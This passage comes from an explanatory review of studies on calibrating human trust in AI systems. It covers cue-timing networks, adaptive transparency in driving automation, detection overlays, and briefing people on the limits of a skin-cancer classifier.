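The researchers tested Pred-RC on distorted images of letters and numbers that people had to read themselves or leave to an AI. They trained the network on 151 people's choices, which it predicted with about 82% accuracy. In the test, Pred-RC controlled when 52 new participants saw the AI's confidence. Their choices stayed about equally good as it was shown less often, whereas the choices of earlier participants, who had seen it at random, got worse.

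Pred-RC could therefore reduce the attention that cues require, but it can wrongly predict whether a person will use the AI. One participant stopped using the AI after watching it fail three times. The network still predicted a 96% chance that this person would use it on the next image, so Pred-RC showed no cue. That image had a blue background, which the AI usually handled well, and the network may have given the background more weight than the recent failures. A similar mistake in a car might leave a driver without a cue just after a frightening error. Fukuchi and Yamada also note that the system does not account for how well the person would do the task.

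*Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020) uses the same mathematical method for driving that Chen and colleagues used for their table-clearing robot. The system estimates two hidden quantities, the driver's trust and workload, from the driver's behaviour. It then adjusts transparency, meaning how much the car shows about what it is doing, because more information can improve trust calibration but also overload the driver.

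*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) describes an online study of such transparency that used a recorded simulator drive. Some participants saw the road scene overlaid with graphics showing what the car had detected, and others saw it without them. The study also varied visibility and the car's reliability.

Showing what the car has detected can reveal mistakes that a confidence display does not. A car that has missed a stopped lorry may still display high confidence, but a driver who sees no marker on the lorry can notice the mistake. Markers would have given drivers on the Swedish test track information they lacked. However, the driver has to look for a missing marker, which is harder than noticing a warning. Reducing the graphics when workload is high could also remove the markers in heavy traffic, when a missed vehicle is most dangerous.

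### Telling people about limits

When a machine can't recognise its own failures in unfamiliar conditions, designers can at least tell people in advance what those conditions are. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) reports modest results from a test of this approach. In the test, 418 people in the UK each received one of five introductions to an AI that looks for skin cancer. One introduction showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's result. Everyone then rated the AI's performance on 15 pictures.

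People who learned about this weakness matched their ratings to the AI's performance somewhat differently from people who received the least information. The difference appeared only in ratings of individual pictures and depended on the measure of performance. The introductions explained about 3% of the variation in how well these ratings matched performance, while the set of pictures a person saw explained more than 30%. Showing examples of confident or unconfident predictions had no clear effect.

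Calibration also didn't improve over the 15 pictures, which is unsurprising because participants never found out the correct diagnoses. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to correct for misleading scores, but they had feedback after every trial, while drivers often get none.

The skin cancer AI also displayed a reliability score, based on whether it processed a picture much as it had processed similar training pictures. In one case, it gave a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of 11. A car could use a similar score to detect unfamiliar surroundings even when its ordinary confidence was high. But every participant saw the reliability score, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

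Repeated exposure may matter more than a single introduction. In a 2025 study, Jansen, Colley and colleagues showed 50 people videos of real driving every morning and evening for three days. Graphics showed the uncertainty in an automated vehicle's detection of pedestrians and vehicles and in its predictions of what the pedestrians would do next. The researchers measured trust, perceived safety and mental workload. This design can track attitudes over several days, but viewers can't take over the driving, so a safety test would need the same displays in a car or simulator.
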